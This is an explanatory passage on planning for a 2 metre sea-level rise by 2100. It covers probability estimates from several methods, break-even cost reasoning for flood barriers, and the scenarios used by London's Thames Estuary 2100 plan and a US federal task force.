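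Giving a probability of more than 2 m seems defensible if it comes with the emissions or warming it assumes and the results of other reasonable methods. For very high emissions or 5 °C of warming, the probability is almost zero in the standard models, just under 5 percent in the fusion, about 10 percent in the weighted elicitation, and between 15 and 20 percent if every expert has equal weight. This range is wide, but it is more useful to a planner than no estimate, because it rules out treating 2 m as either impossible or expected.

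### What planners do with a 2 metre scenario

The exact probability matters only for some decisions. Suppose that building a flood barrier to withstand a 2 m rise costs an extra £10 million and would prevent £500 million of damage if the sea rose that far. Ignoring discounting and other benefits, the extra height is worth building if the chance of such a rise is above 10/500, or 2 percent, so it is worth building if the overall chance is 3 percent but not if it is 1 percent. If the damage would be £10 billion, the break-even chance is 0.1 percent, and the extra height is worth building under every estimate in the table of overall chances. If the damage would be £50 million, the break-even chance is 20 percent, and the extra height is not worth building under any of them.

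Planners can often build for a central projection and keep the option of raising the defences later, using the high-end scenario to check that nothing they do now would prevent that. This approach suits a dyke better than a nuclear power station or a storm-surge barrier, which take decades to plan and last for generations.

Planners for London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan introduced a scenario called H++ for a highly unlikely but possible rise, and first set its upper end at a 4.2 m rise in extreme water level by 2100. In 2009, after reviewing newer evidence on Greenland and West Antarctica, they lowered it to 2.7 m, of which 2 m is the rise in average sea level and the rest is storm surge. According to van de Wal and colleagues, British planners were still using that figure in 2022.

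In the United States, a federal task force published five national planning scenarios in 2022. In the highest, global sea level in 2100 is 2.0 m above its 2000 level. The highest scenario in the task force's previous report, from 2017, was 2.5 m. Both governments use 2 m to test whether plans would still work in a very bad outcome, and both previously used a higher figure.

Van de Wal and colleagues compare such scenarios with an older engineering standard. After the Mississippi flood of 1927, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed its defences for the "maximum probable flood" and rejected a larger "maximum possible flood" as too implausible to justify the cost. Van de Wal and colleagues also advise planners to review all the evidence at regular intervals rather than change their scenarios whenever a striking new study appears.

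Waiting for clearer signs has a limit, however, because in the simulations that Kopp and colleagues used, the amount of ice Antarctica loses by 2050 is almost uncorrelated with the amount it loses by 2100. A planner who intends to raise a barrier only once the sea is clearly on course for 2 m would need to finish the work within a few decades of the first warning.
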